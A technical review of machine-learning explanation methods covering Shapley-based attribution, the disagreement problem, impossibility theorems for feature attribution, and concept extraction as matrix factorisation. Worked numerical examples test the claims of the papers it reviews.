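Jethani and colleagues, including Covert and Lee, introduced FastSHAP in 2021. It trains a network to output Shapley values in a single pass, so the original model no longer has to process thousands of altered inputs for each explanation. *Explaining by Removing* predicted that more methods would use such learned explainers, and notes in a footnote that one for Shapley values had appeared while the paper was under review. But L2X and others had used learned explainers since 2018, and FastSHAP's training objective is the weighted regression from Kernel SHAP, so FastSHAP depends more on that regression than on the classification of 26 methods in *Explaining by Removing*.

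### Functional decomposition

A different line of work rewrites the model itself as a sum of pieces, one for each subset of features. The piece for a subset S is what remains of v(S) after subtracting the pieces of all smaller subsets:

g_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L), summed over all subsets L of S

The Shapley value splits each piece equally among its features, so φᵢ is the sum of g_S/|S| over all subsets S that contain i.

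In the copied-feature example, marginal removal gives x₁ a piece of 1, x₂ a piece of 0 and the pair a piece of 0. Conditional removal gives 1, 1 and −1. The model f = x₁ has no interaction, so the −1 comes entirely from the dependence between the features. Splitting it equally gives each feature a Shapley value of 1 − ½ = ½. Unlike the Shapley values alone, the decomposition shows where the disputed half comes from.

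Bordt and von Luxburg showed in 2023 that Shapley-based explanations and additive decompositions correspond one to one. The connection is simplest for an additive model, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, in which every feature has its own curve. Marginal removal then leaves only single-feature pieces, and each Shapley value equals the height of that feature's curve minus its average. One number per feature cannot represent interactions, so Bordt and von Luxburg proposed n-Shapley values, which also score groups of up to n features, and related them to two existing interaction scores. The correspondence is more than a change of notation, because users can learn from it when ordinary Shapley values omit part of the model's structure.

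Gevaert and Saeys extend the link beyond Shapley values. They specify a method by the behaviour it explains, the decomposition it uses, and the constants it uses to combine the values v(S) into scores. They credit Covert and colleagues with the three choices their scheme builds on. They also prove that every valid additive decomposition fits their general construction, but nearly universal coverage is built into the construction because the formula for g_S can be inverted. Given any set of pieces, one can add up those that involve only known features and call the total v(S).

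Gevaert and Saeys's more valuable contribution is a set of axioms about the model rather than the value function. One such axiom requires that a feature the model ignores gets a score of zero. They prove sufficient conditions for a decomposition to satisfy axioms of this kind. These results cover many methods at once and address the gap that Sundararajan and Najmi, and Janzing and colleagues, had pointed out in 2019.

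Gevaert and Saeys also use the framework to develop faster approximations of existing methods. Once the pieces are known, the formula for φᵢ requires only weighted sums to compute the scores, with no further runs of the model. There are 2ᵈ pieces, so the saving depends on large groups of features having little effect. This counts as a new method, but it comes more from the decomposition than from the unification.

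In 2025, Fumagalli and colleagues built a similar framework from game theory and functional ANOVA, the decomposition that Herren and Hahn had related to SHAP. The framework classifies methods by how they treat the feature distribution and how they treat interactions. This separates the two sources of the −1 above, since a piece for a pair of features can come from the model or from correlations in the data.

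### Five choices and a reporting checklist

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) return to individual predictions and include the gradient methods that the removal framework leaves out. Their survey draws on 105 works and organises the methods by five choices.

| Choice | What it determines | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the absence of a feature means | SHAP, Kernel SHAP, TreeSHAP |
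| Reference | What the prediction is compared with | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | The route from the reference to the input | Integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as local | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network | LRP, DeepLIFT |

The taxonomy is best described as consolidation, because its five choices do not form one formula as the removal framework's three do. Most methods involve only some of the five, and the choices overlap. For instance, a marginal value function already contains a reference distribution. The list also omits how a method summarises the value function, which can change the result. With the same conditional rule, removing one feature at a time gave scores of 0 and 0, while Shapley values gave ½ and ½.

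Marginal and conditional removal yield the same Shapley values when the features are independent, but they can also do so when the features are dependent. For f = x₁, the two rules agree whenever the average of x₁ is the same for every value of x₂, even if the two features are related in some other way. Sarpong and Commey's statement that the Shapley values differ whenever the features are not independent is therefore too strong.

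Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions and that researchers should report them along with the scores. They propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions. In the copied-feature example, a reader who sees only ½ and ½ cannot tell whether the model uses x₂. If the paper also said that the scores came from conditional removal, the reader would know that correlation alone can produce them. Disclosure would also help when two auditors disagree about whether to count a redundant feature, because each auditor's report would list the features it included. The checklist requires no new theorem, and its value depends on whether researchers and journals adopt it.

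## Local function approximation and the impossibility results, from 2021

A checklist like Sarpong and Commey's records the choices that produced an explanation, but doesn't help readers decide which choices to make. They face that decision when several methods disagree about the same prediction. A 2022 framework traced such disagreements to the different neighbourhoods in which the methods approximate a model, and offered a rule for choosing among the methods. An impossibility theorem from the same year cast doubt on whether popular attribution methods can answer users' questions at all.

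### How often explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They did not count differences in the size of the scores, since 24 of the 25 thought scores from different methods were not comparable.

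Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures, such as the share of top features that two explanations have in common. They used these measures to compare LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. On a network trained to predict criminal risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For news sentences, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001.

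In a further study, 25 researchers and practitioners each looked at five pairs of explanations. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. Common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their own intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no way to decide. These 12 people make up the paper's headline figure of 86% without a principled approach. The other two used some measure of fidelity.

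Some of the measured disagreement arises only because the scores mean different things. As in the investment example, slopes and contributions can rank features differently without either being wrong. On the criminal risk data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This held even for logistic regression, so the disagreement doesn't require a complicated model.

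### SmoothGrad and C-LIME

A year earlier, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, had proved that two methods from different families agree. C-LIME is a simplified LIME for continuous features. It draws inputs from a normal distribution centred on x and fits an ordinary linear regression to the model's outputs, without LIME's distance weights, complexity penalty or sorting of feature values into bins. SmoothGrad draws the same inputs and averages the gradients. With enough samples, both return

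Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

where a is the random input and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise.

For C-LIME, this is the standard formula for regression coefficients. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, which states that if a is normally distributed, its covariance with f(a) equals Σ times the average gradient. For example, if f(x) = x³ and a has mean 1 and variance 1, the gradient 3a² averages 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The covariance of a and a³ is also 6, and dividing it by the variance of 1 gives a regression slope of 6. The plain gradient at x = 1 is only 3. The average is higher because it includes steeper parts of the curve nearby.

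Agarwal and colleagues used the equivalence to prove a new result. They showed that SmoothGrad's explanations cannot change abruptly between nearby inputs if the model's gradient is bounded, and the equivalence extended this guarantee to C-LIME. No variant of LIME had previously been proven robust. The constant in their theorem is too small, but doubling it fixes the error. For f = |x| and noise with standard deviation σ, SmoothGrad's score changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ near zero, while the theorem as stated allows only 0.5/σ.

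They also derived bounds on how many samples each method needs. The bound for C-LIME grows much faster with the number of features than the bound for SmoothGrad, which also converged faster in their experiments, so someone who can compute gradients has little reason to run C-LIME. The unification is modest because it covers only two methods, one of them defined for the purpose. It still produced a theorem and a practical recommendation, although neither applies to standard LIME.

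### Eight methods as linear fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extended the idea to eight methods. They define an explanation of f at x₀ as the simple model g that minimises

E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

where ξ is a random change to the input and ℓ is a loss that measures the mismatch between f and g. The distribution of the altered inputs is the neighbourhood. In all eight cases g is linear, and its weights are the explanation. The loss compares either outputs (squared error) or gradients (gradient matching).

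| Method | Altered inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Input plus normal noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus normal noise | Gradient matching |
| Plain gradient | Input plus vanishingly small noise | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | Input times a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | Input times a number close to 1 | Gradient matching |
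| LIME | Random features set to zero, with more weight near the input | Squared error |
| Kernel SHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Squared error on the drop in output |

For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the gradient is 2. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of 0, averages the slope 2x between 0 and 1 and returns 1. Each method gives the right slope for its own neighbourhood. If x rises to 1.01, the output rises by 0.0201, and a slope of 2 predicts 0.02 while a slope of 1 predicts 0.01. If x falls to 0, the output falls by 1, exactly as a slope of 1 predicts, while a slope of 2 predicts a fall of 2.

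Integrated gradients fits the framework less naturally away from x = 1. At x = 3, the average slope from 0 is 3, but integrated gradients multiplies it by the input and returns 9, the total change in output. Han and colleagues handle this by fitting a line in the scaling factor instead of in x. They need a similar change of variable for gradient × input, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion. But their definition requires f and g to take the same inputs, and a loss of zero to mean that f and g agree on the neighbourhood. Only C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient strictly meet that definition.

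Six popular methods do not fit the framework even on the looser reading: DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad. The case for excluding DeepLIFT is strong, because its scores depend on how a network is built as well as on the function it computes. Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM and its relatives because they consider the heatmaps independent of the model. That is harder to accept, since Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues. Still, the framework excludes methods for stated reasons, so we learn more about a method from its inclusion here than from its inclusion in a framework that admits any list of numbers.

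### The no-free-lunch theorem

Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss, over the whole input domain, that any simple model in the class G can achieve when approximating the model f. Han and colleagues prove that if an explanation g has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). They call this a no-free-lunch theorem for explanation methods and conclude that no method can be best everywhere.

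The proof finds the input where g's error is largest and uses the line segment from x₀ to that input as the new neighbourhood. For example, with absolute error as the loss, the best linear approximation to x² between 0 and 2 is 2x − ½, which is off by ½ at 0, 1 and 2. The tangent at x = 1 is 2x − 1, which is nearly exact close to 1 but off by 1 at both ends. The theorem guarantees a neighbourhood where the tangent has an error of at least ½, such as the segment from 1 to 0.

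This amounts to the fact that a line cannot match a curve everywhere. Over the whole domain, the largest error of any line is at least as large as that of the best line, by the definition of "best". The proof never uses the premise that g fits the first neighbourhood well, so the theorem does not show that greater accuracy in one place requires less accuracy elsewhere. It also concerns only a single worst input, however unlikely, and does not compare methods. By the standard of this report, the theorem relabels a fact about approximation. The accompanying advice to specify a neighbourhood before looking for the best explanation is sound, but does not depend on the theorem.

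### Model recovery and its uses

Han and colleagues propose a criterion for choosing among methods, called model recovery. If the model belongs to the simple class, some setting of the noise must make the method return the model exactly. On the linear model 3a + 2b at a = 1 and b = 4, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient return the weights 3 and 2 and pass. The other five return 3 and 8, the weights times the inputs, and fail. For continuous data, they therefore recommend the three methods that pass, along with versions of integrated gradients and gradient × input that omit the final multiplication by the input. For binary data, they recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion.

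The criterion favours slopes over contributions, with no argument for the preference. A score of 8 is the correct value for b's contribution, and a user who knows that b = 4 can divide by 4 to get the weight. The recommendation for binary data also fails for a feature that is already 0. Setting it to 0 changes nothing, so none of the three methods can recover its weight. A linear model has no interactions, so it can't be used to test how a method handles them.

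Han and colleagues ran experiments on data about life expectancy in 193 countries and applications for home-equity credit. The framework's versions of seven methods gave nearly the same scores as standard software, and on linear regression the methods returned the weights or the weights times the inputs, as predicted. Both results mainly confirm the algebra. In a third experiment, they altered the features that each method rated least important and measured how little the output changed. The methods that multiply by the input did best when features were replaced with zero, and SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when noise was added. Covert and colleagues had already found that tests favour explanations that remove features in the same way the test does. Han and colleagues' most useful finding extends this to gradients.

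The framework is also meant to generate new methods. The paper's one example is SparseSmoothGrad, which adds a penalty of 1 for every non-zero weight. Han and colleagues did not test it, and they state that it has no closed-form solution. It does have one, because the expected loss separates by feature. The solution keeps every SmoothGrad score larger than 1 in absolute value and sets the rest to zero.

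There is little sign that other researchers have used the recovery criterion to choose or build a method. Zhang and colleagues restate the framework's table and its condition on the loss. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) cites the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that researchers should check claims about explanations with several methods. Elangovan and Ting measured the overlap between heatmaps from before and after fine-tuning for three chest X-ray networks. InceptionV3 looked more stable than DenseNet201 with LayerCAM (0.777 against 0.699) but less stable with Grad-CAM++ (0.643 against 0.690). This reversal supports their argument, but the theorem does not, because Grad-CAM++ is one of the six methods outside the framework.

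Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, instead trained models so that explanation methods agree about them. This lets researchers adjust how much the methods disagree, but it changes the model and doesn't show which explanation of the original was right.

The later test most similar to model recovery appears in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026). Selbæk and Hammer trace it to studies in which people predict a model's behaviour from explanations. They turn an explanation into one curve per feature, add up the curves, and measure how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on new data. Their test also grades explanations of complex models, whereas model recovery applies only to simple ones.

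Selbæk and Hammer compared SHAP, LIME and two methods that plot a feature's average effect, using 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs. When the features were independent, partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction for each value of a feature, did slightly better than SHAP. On real data with dependent features, SHAP did best. Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations on purpose and found that two established quality measures gave the damaged versions better scores. Their results help users more than a pass or fail on linear models, although explanations get no credit for describing interactions between features, because a sum of curves cannot represent them.

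### The impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods

In the no-free-lunch theorem, a critic chooses the neighbourhood in which an explanation fails. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

They consider a user who wants to know what happens to the output when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value. The user must decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of correctly recognising a rising model, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognising a falling one, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading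 its scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets ½ for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify.
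- The feature can take values beyond the interval of width 2δ, and the baseline has some probability of falling there.
- The class of possible models includes every function that behaves in the specified way inside the interval and consists of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

One-feature models show why it holds. At the input x = 2 with a baseline of 0, both |x − 1| and 2 − |x − 1| output 1 at the input and 1 at the baseline. Completeness therefore requires a score of 0 for both, although near x = 2 the first rises and the second falls. Conversely, |x − 1| and x − 1 are identical near x = 2, but their scores are 0 and 2. The general proof likewise keeps the model's behaviour inside the interval and changes it outside to give the score any desired value.

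This is a worst-case result, and it does not show that training produces such models. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time whenever the baseline average of xⁿ lies between ½ and 1. The condition printed in 2022 is not enough. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.9, the score is 0.19a − 0.1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ only when a lies between 0.50 and 0.53, which happens about 1% of the time. The statement holds if the baseline also has a mean of zero.

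### The experiments and the proposed remedy

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the attributions predicted which direction of change raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat chance on images.

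The results agree with the theorem, but the ones about direction have a simpler explanation. The test assumes that a high score means raising the feature raises the output. For the linear model 3a with a baseline of 0, the score at a = −1 is −3, even though raising a raises the output. Roughly half of all inputs lie below an average baseline, so the assumption would fail about half the time even on linear models, to which the theorem does not apply. This problem would also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, since no input lies below the minimum. The experiment is good evidence against a common way of reading attributions, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no usable information.

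Their remedy is to define the end task first and then query the model directly. For example, to find out whether a model is sensitive to a watermark, one can randomly change the watermark's pixels many times and check whether the output changes. They calculate that for a ten-pixel watermark, about 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms, assuming the output changes no faster than the input. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels, but for a single feature the method takes little compute, and the user gets an answer without needing an attribution.

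The proof uses only completeness and linearity, which researchers had treated as desirable properties of attributions since 2017. It didn't need a shared formalism like the one Han and colleagues proposed. One proof therefore covers SHAP, integrated gradients and any later method with these two properties. This is a benefit of axioms, though anyone could have checked the |x − 1| example for each method separately in one line.

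### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the gradient detects local sensitivity perfectly if the interval is small enough. This is true for any given smooth model, but no single interval is small enough for all models, because a model can be flat at x and have a spike right beside it.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) built a theory around this limit in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the models in a class that give the known prediction at x, then keep only those that also have the given explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set has a lower Rademacher complexity, meaning that its members are worse at fitting random labels. Gradients are uninformative for the class of all bounded differentiable functions, because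 altering such a function in a tiny region around x can change its slope at x without changing its values at the sampled points. SHAP is also uninformative for the class of all decision trees.

Both gradients and SHAP become informative if the user knows that the model is simple. For gradients, this means that the slope and curvature are small, and for SHAP, that the trees are shallow. Another option is to guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, had already defined a local explanation as a region together with a simple classifier for it.

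These results are broader than the 2022 theorem because they also cover gradients, rules and counterfactual examples. But "informative" here means informative about the model at other inputs. The exact slope at x is still a fact about the model, and may be what a user wants to know. Trained networks are also a small subset of all differentiable functions. Günther and colleagues have shown that defending these explanations requires evidence that the particular model is simple or smooth, and explanations usually come without such evidence.

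Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that it leaves no ties. If retraining can produce two models that rely on the features in opposite orders, a faithful ranking must reverse between them, which stability rules out. They verified this four-line proof and their other theorems in the proof assistant Lean. The contradiction follows almost directly from the definitions. The result doesn't make the ranking of any one model wrong, because a model that relies on x₁ really does differ from one that relies on its copy x₂.

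The more useful part is the accompanying measurement, in which Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. The average describes what these models have in common, so it suits someone studying the data but not someone auditing the one model in use. Caraker and colleagues also misreport the earlier theorem as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which is why the theorem applies to them.

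New unifications have continued to appear alongside these negative results. *GRALIS* combines the coalitions of Shapley values with the path of integrated gradients in a single formula. Its generality comes from the Riesz representation theorem, a standard result that any continuous linear functional can be written as a weighted integral. Every continuous linear attribution method can therefore be written this way, one feature at a time. The paper acknowledges that Han and colleagues, among others, had already put several of these methods in a common framework.

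The combined method is new, but its scores don't always add up to the full change in output from the baseline, as those of Shapley values and integrated gradients do. For a × b at a = b = 1 with a zero baseline, those two methods each distribute the full output of 1. *GRALIS* distributes only ½, because it credits an interaction among d features with 1/d of its value. The paper derives the exact shortfall, so users can correct for it. The evidence that the combination helps in practice is thin. It consists of a preliminary test of one network on 1,187 breast-tissue images, and the comparison with standard methods is left to a companion paper. The impossibility theorem also still applies. With one feature and uniform weights along the path, the method's score is again the difference between the output and the baseline output, so |x − 1| and 2 − |x − 1| both still score 0 at x = 2.

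## Concept extraction recast as matrix factorisation, from 2018

The impossibility theorem limits what users can learn about a model from feature scores. A simpler problem with images is that their features are pixels, and a single pixel means little to a person. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) point out that a heatmap covers only one image and that users cannot choose which property it highlights. If the ears are bright in one cat's heatmap and dark in another's, users cannot tell from the heatmaps how much ears matter for the class "cat".

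Tests with users gave researchers another reason to look for concepts rather than important pixels. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on vision models, reports that attribution methods were good enough to identify biases in simple settings but of little use in complex ones. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". A heatmap shows which regions mattered but doesn't explain the mistake. CRAFT traces the mistake to two concepts, dirt and ski pants, which are common in photographs of people with shovels.

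### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues define a concept by examples. To study stripes, an analyst collects perhaps 30 striped pictures and a set of random ones, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

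The analyst then asks whether moving an activation in that direction raises the score of a class such as "zebra". If h(a) is the class score computed from the activations a, the sensitivity to the concept is the directional derivative

∇h(a) · v

The method, called TCAV, measures the share of zebra pictures for which this number is positive, regardless of its size. Training on random pictures also produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from ½. In widely used image networks, they found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

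TCAV can only test concepts that an analyst has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removed this restriction with a method called ACE. It cuts 50 pictures of one class into segments at three resolutions, resizes each segment and passes it through the network. K-means then groups segments with similar activations, and each cluster becomes a concept. ACE discards outliers and ranks the concepts by their TCAV scores.

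Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six images. The participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. This shows that the clusters are coherent, but not that the network uses them. A second experiment tested whether it does, using 1,000 pictures. The top five concepts were enough to recover about 80% of the network's accuracy, and removing them led to errors on more than 80% of the pictures it had classified correctly. ACE also found that players' jerseys mattered more than the ball for the class "basketball". The researchers inspected 50 training pictures of that class and saw a jersey in 48.

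### Components, parts and CRAFT

Clustering assigns each segment to only one concept, even if the segment shows both a wheel and a window. Later methods describe an activation as a mixture of concepts. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. It can miss a concept that every picture shares, such as the head in pictures of dogs, because a constant feature adds no variation. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows only positive amounts of each concept, so concepts add up and never cancel. Ruihan Zhang and four co-authors applied such factorisations to activations in their 2021 method, ICE.

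CRAFT also uses NMF, but on random crops of images. ACE surrounds each segment with a filler colour, which could bias the activations, whereas many modern networks were already trained on crops. CRAFT selects images by the class the network predicts rather than their true label, so its concepts can also explain the network's mistakes.

Fel and colleagues added three techniques. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT splits it into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops that show it most strongly and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. It scores importance with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from randomly scaling one concept up or down. It also draws a separate heatmap for each concept. In a test of how well explanations help people predict a network's output, CRAFT significantly improved on earlier methods in two of three scenarios.

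### One factorisation, different constraints

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) write all these extraction methods as a single problem. Let each row of the matrix A hold the activations for one picture. The task is to find codes U and a dictionary V that minimise

‖A − UVᵀ‖²

where each column of V is a concept vector, called an atom, and each row of U states how much of each atom a picture contains. The methods differ only in the constraints they place on U and V.

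Take the activation (3, 1) and the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1). The table shows the best result under each constraint.

| Constraint | Method | Result for (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One code is 1 and the others are 0 | K-means, in ACE | Codes 0 and 1 give (1, 1), with a squared error of 4 |
| Codes and atoms are non-negative | NMF, in ICE and CRAFT | Codes 2 and 1 give (3, 1), with no error |
| Atoms are perpendicular | PCA | These atoms are not allowed, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) with codes 3 and 1 give no error |
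| A network computes the codes, and at most K are non-zero | Sparse autoencoder | With K = 1, codes 3 and 0 give (3, 0), with a squared error of 1 |

Clustering and the sparse autoencoder with K = 1 both represent each input with a single atom, but they assign different atoms because only the autoencoder can scale its atom.

In the same example, NMF could equally well return the perpendicular atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), because they contain no negative entries and also reconstruct the activations with no error. A larger set of activations narrows the choice but may still leave more than one solution. A low reconstruction error therefore cannot show which concepts the network uses.

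### The comparison of extraction methods

Fel and colleagues compared PCA, K-means and NMF on three image networks, using ten ImageNet classes and 16,000 images per class. They took reconstruction error and sparsity from dictionary learning and added three other measures. For these, they compared the concepts extracted from different subsets of the data, measured how far the rebuilt activations as a whole differ from the real ones, and checked whether each rebuilt activation lies near a real one. The table gives four of the results for ResNet-50. Lower is better except for the share of zero codes.

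| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of zero codes | Instability across subsets | Distance to nearest real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Some of these results follow from the constraints alone. A theorem from 1936 guarantees that PCA has the lowest reconstruction error, and K-means sets all but one code to zero by definition. The real finding is the size of the gaps, with NMF's error only 3–6% higher than PCA's across the three networks and its concepts much more stable. This is a good argument for NMF as a compromise, but none of the five measures tests whether people can name the concepts or whether the network relies on them.

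### Concept importance as feature attribution

A concept can help rebuild an activation without affecting the prediction. For example, grass may appear in most photographs of St Bernards even if it has no effect on the network's output. ACE, ICE and CRAFT therefore score the importance of each concept in a second step, which Fel and colleagues recast as feature attribution. They feed the rebuilt activation uVᵀ into the rest of the network, g, and treat the codes u as the input features of g(uVᵀ). By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to one code is the directional derivative along its atom, so TCAV is a version of the plain gradient. CRAFT's Sobol indices were already an attribution method for pixels. Seven more attribution methods can be applied to concepts directly, including integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and occlusion.

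Suppose the next layer computes 2a₁ + a₂ from the activation (a₁, a₂), so (3, 1) gives an output of 7. With the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1), the codes for this activation are 2 and 1. The output rises by 2 per unit of the first code and by 3 per unit of the second, so the gradient ranks the second concept higher. Gradient × input multiplies each slope by its code, which gives 4 and 3. These add up to 7 and rank the first concept higher. Setting the first code to zero lowers the output to 3, while setting the second to zero lowers it to 4.

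The same move allows tests of importance scores. C-Deletion removes concepts in order of importance and measures how fast the output falls. C-Insertion adds them to an empty code and measures how fast the output rises. C-μFidelity applies the correlation test of sensitivity-n to random groups of concepts.

The paper's main theorem is that gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and a masking method called RISE are optimal on all three metrics in the penultimate layer. There, the class score, before the network converts it into a probability, is a linear function of the activations, so each concept adds a fixed amount to it, the concept's code times its slope. All four methods rank concepts by that amount. The proof uses matroid theory, but the result is easy to see without it, because removing the largest term first lowers a sum fastest.

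As with the model 3a + 2b, agreement on a linear function proves little about the methods. But the linearity has two practical consequences that the paper doesn't spell out. First, each concept has the same slope for every picture in this layer, so its TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, and TCAV cannot rank two concepts that both raise the output. Second, Fel and colleagues recommend integrated gradients for the penultimate layer and compute it from 30 gradients, but with a zero baseline, gradient × input gives the same scores from one. The match doesn't show in their appendix because it derives half the correct value for integrated gradients, though this error doesn't change the ranking.

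The metrics also don't account for reconstruction error, because they test the explanation against g(uVᵀ), the output for the rebuilt activation. In the example, K-means rebuilds (3, 1) as (1, 1), which changes the output from 7 to 3. Occlusion would give the second concept a score of 3 and pass every test, although the explanation leaves out more than half of the real output. The reconstruction errors of 0.54 to 0.66 on ResNet-50 suggest that this matters in practice.

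On ResNet-50, extraction and importance scores both improved towards the end of the network. This is expected for importance scores, because the remaining computation becomes closer to linear. The recommendation to use the penultimate layer also conflicts with the reason for CRAFT's recursion, which is that late layers merge concepts that earlier layers keep apart. In experiments with people, splitting concepts at an earlier layer produced more coherent groups. The computation after those earlier layers is non-linear, so the choice of attribution method matters again, and the impossibility theorem may apply to concept scores as it does to pixel scores.

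### What the recasting added

The factorisation itself was not new. Fel and colleagues cite a 2005 result that NMF becomes equivalent to K-means if its atoms must also be perpendicular. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) had already divided concept extraction into clustering and matrix factorisation. In 2019, without the framework, Ghorbani and colleagues had also adapted two attribution metrics from pixels to concepts. One identifies the smallest set of concepts sufficient for a prediction, and the other identifies the smallest set whose removal destroys it.

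The framework contributed more to the comparison of methods. ACE treats a cluster centre as a concept to test, so there is little reason to measure how well it reconstructs an activation until someone describes clustering as a form of reconstruction. The table of errors, zeros and instability makes sense only under that description. Earlier researchers could have computed the same table, so this contribution is a useful consolidation.

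The framework also led to a new way to group pictures that the network classifies for similar reasons. ACE and CRAFT rank concepts for a whole class, whereas Fel and colleagues used the concept scores that attribution gives each picture. For the class "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the pictures. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. The same analysis traced the misclassification of an orange to its peel. Someone could have computed such scores from TCAV's derivatives without the framework, but treating codes as features made the step obvious.

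### Concept cones

The 2023 framework covers concepts that an algorithm extracts without labels. A concept bottleneck model instead learns concepts that people have chosen. It first predicts labelled properties, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the species from those properties alone. Rocchi–Henry, Fel and Franchi (2025) argue in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders share one geometry.

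Both kinds of model have non-negative codes, so the points that a dictionary can produce form a cone. For the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1), the cone contains every point on or between the two rays from the origin through the atoms. It includes (3, 1) but not (0, 1), which would need codes of −1 and 1. The point in the cone nearest to (0, 1) is (½, ½). The framework does not cover all the earlier methods equally well, since PCA allows negative codes and K-means can produce only its cluster centres.

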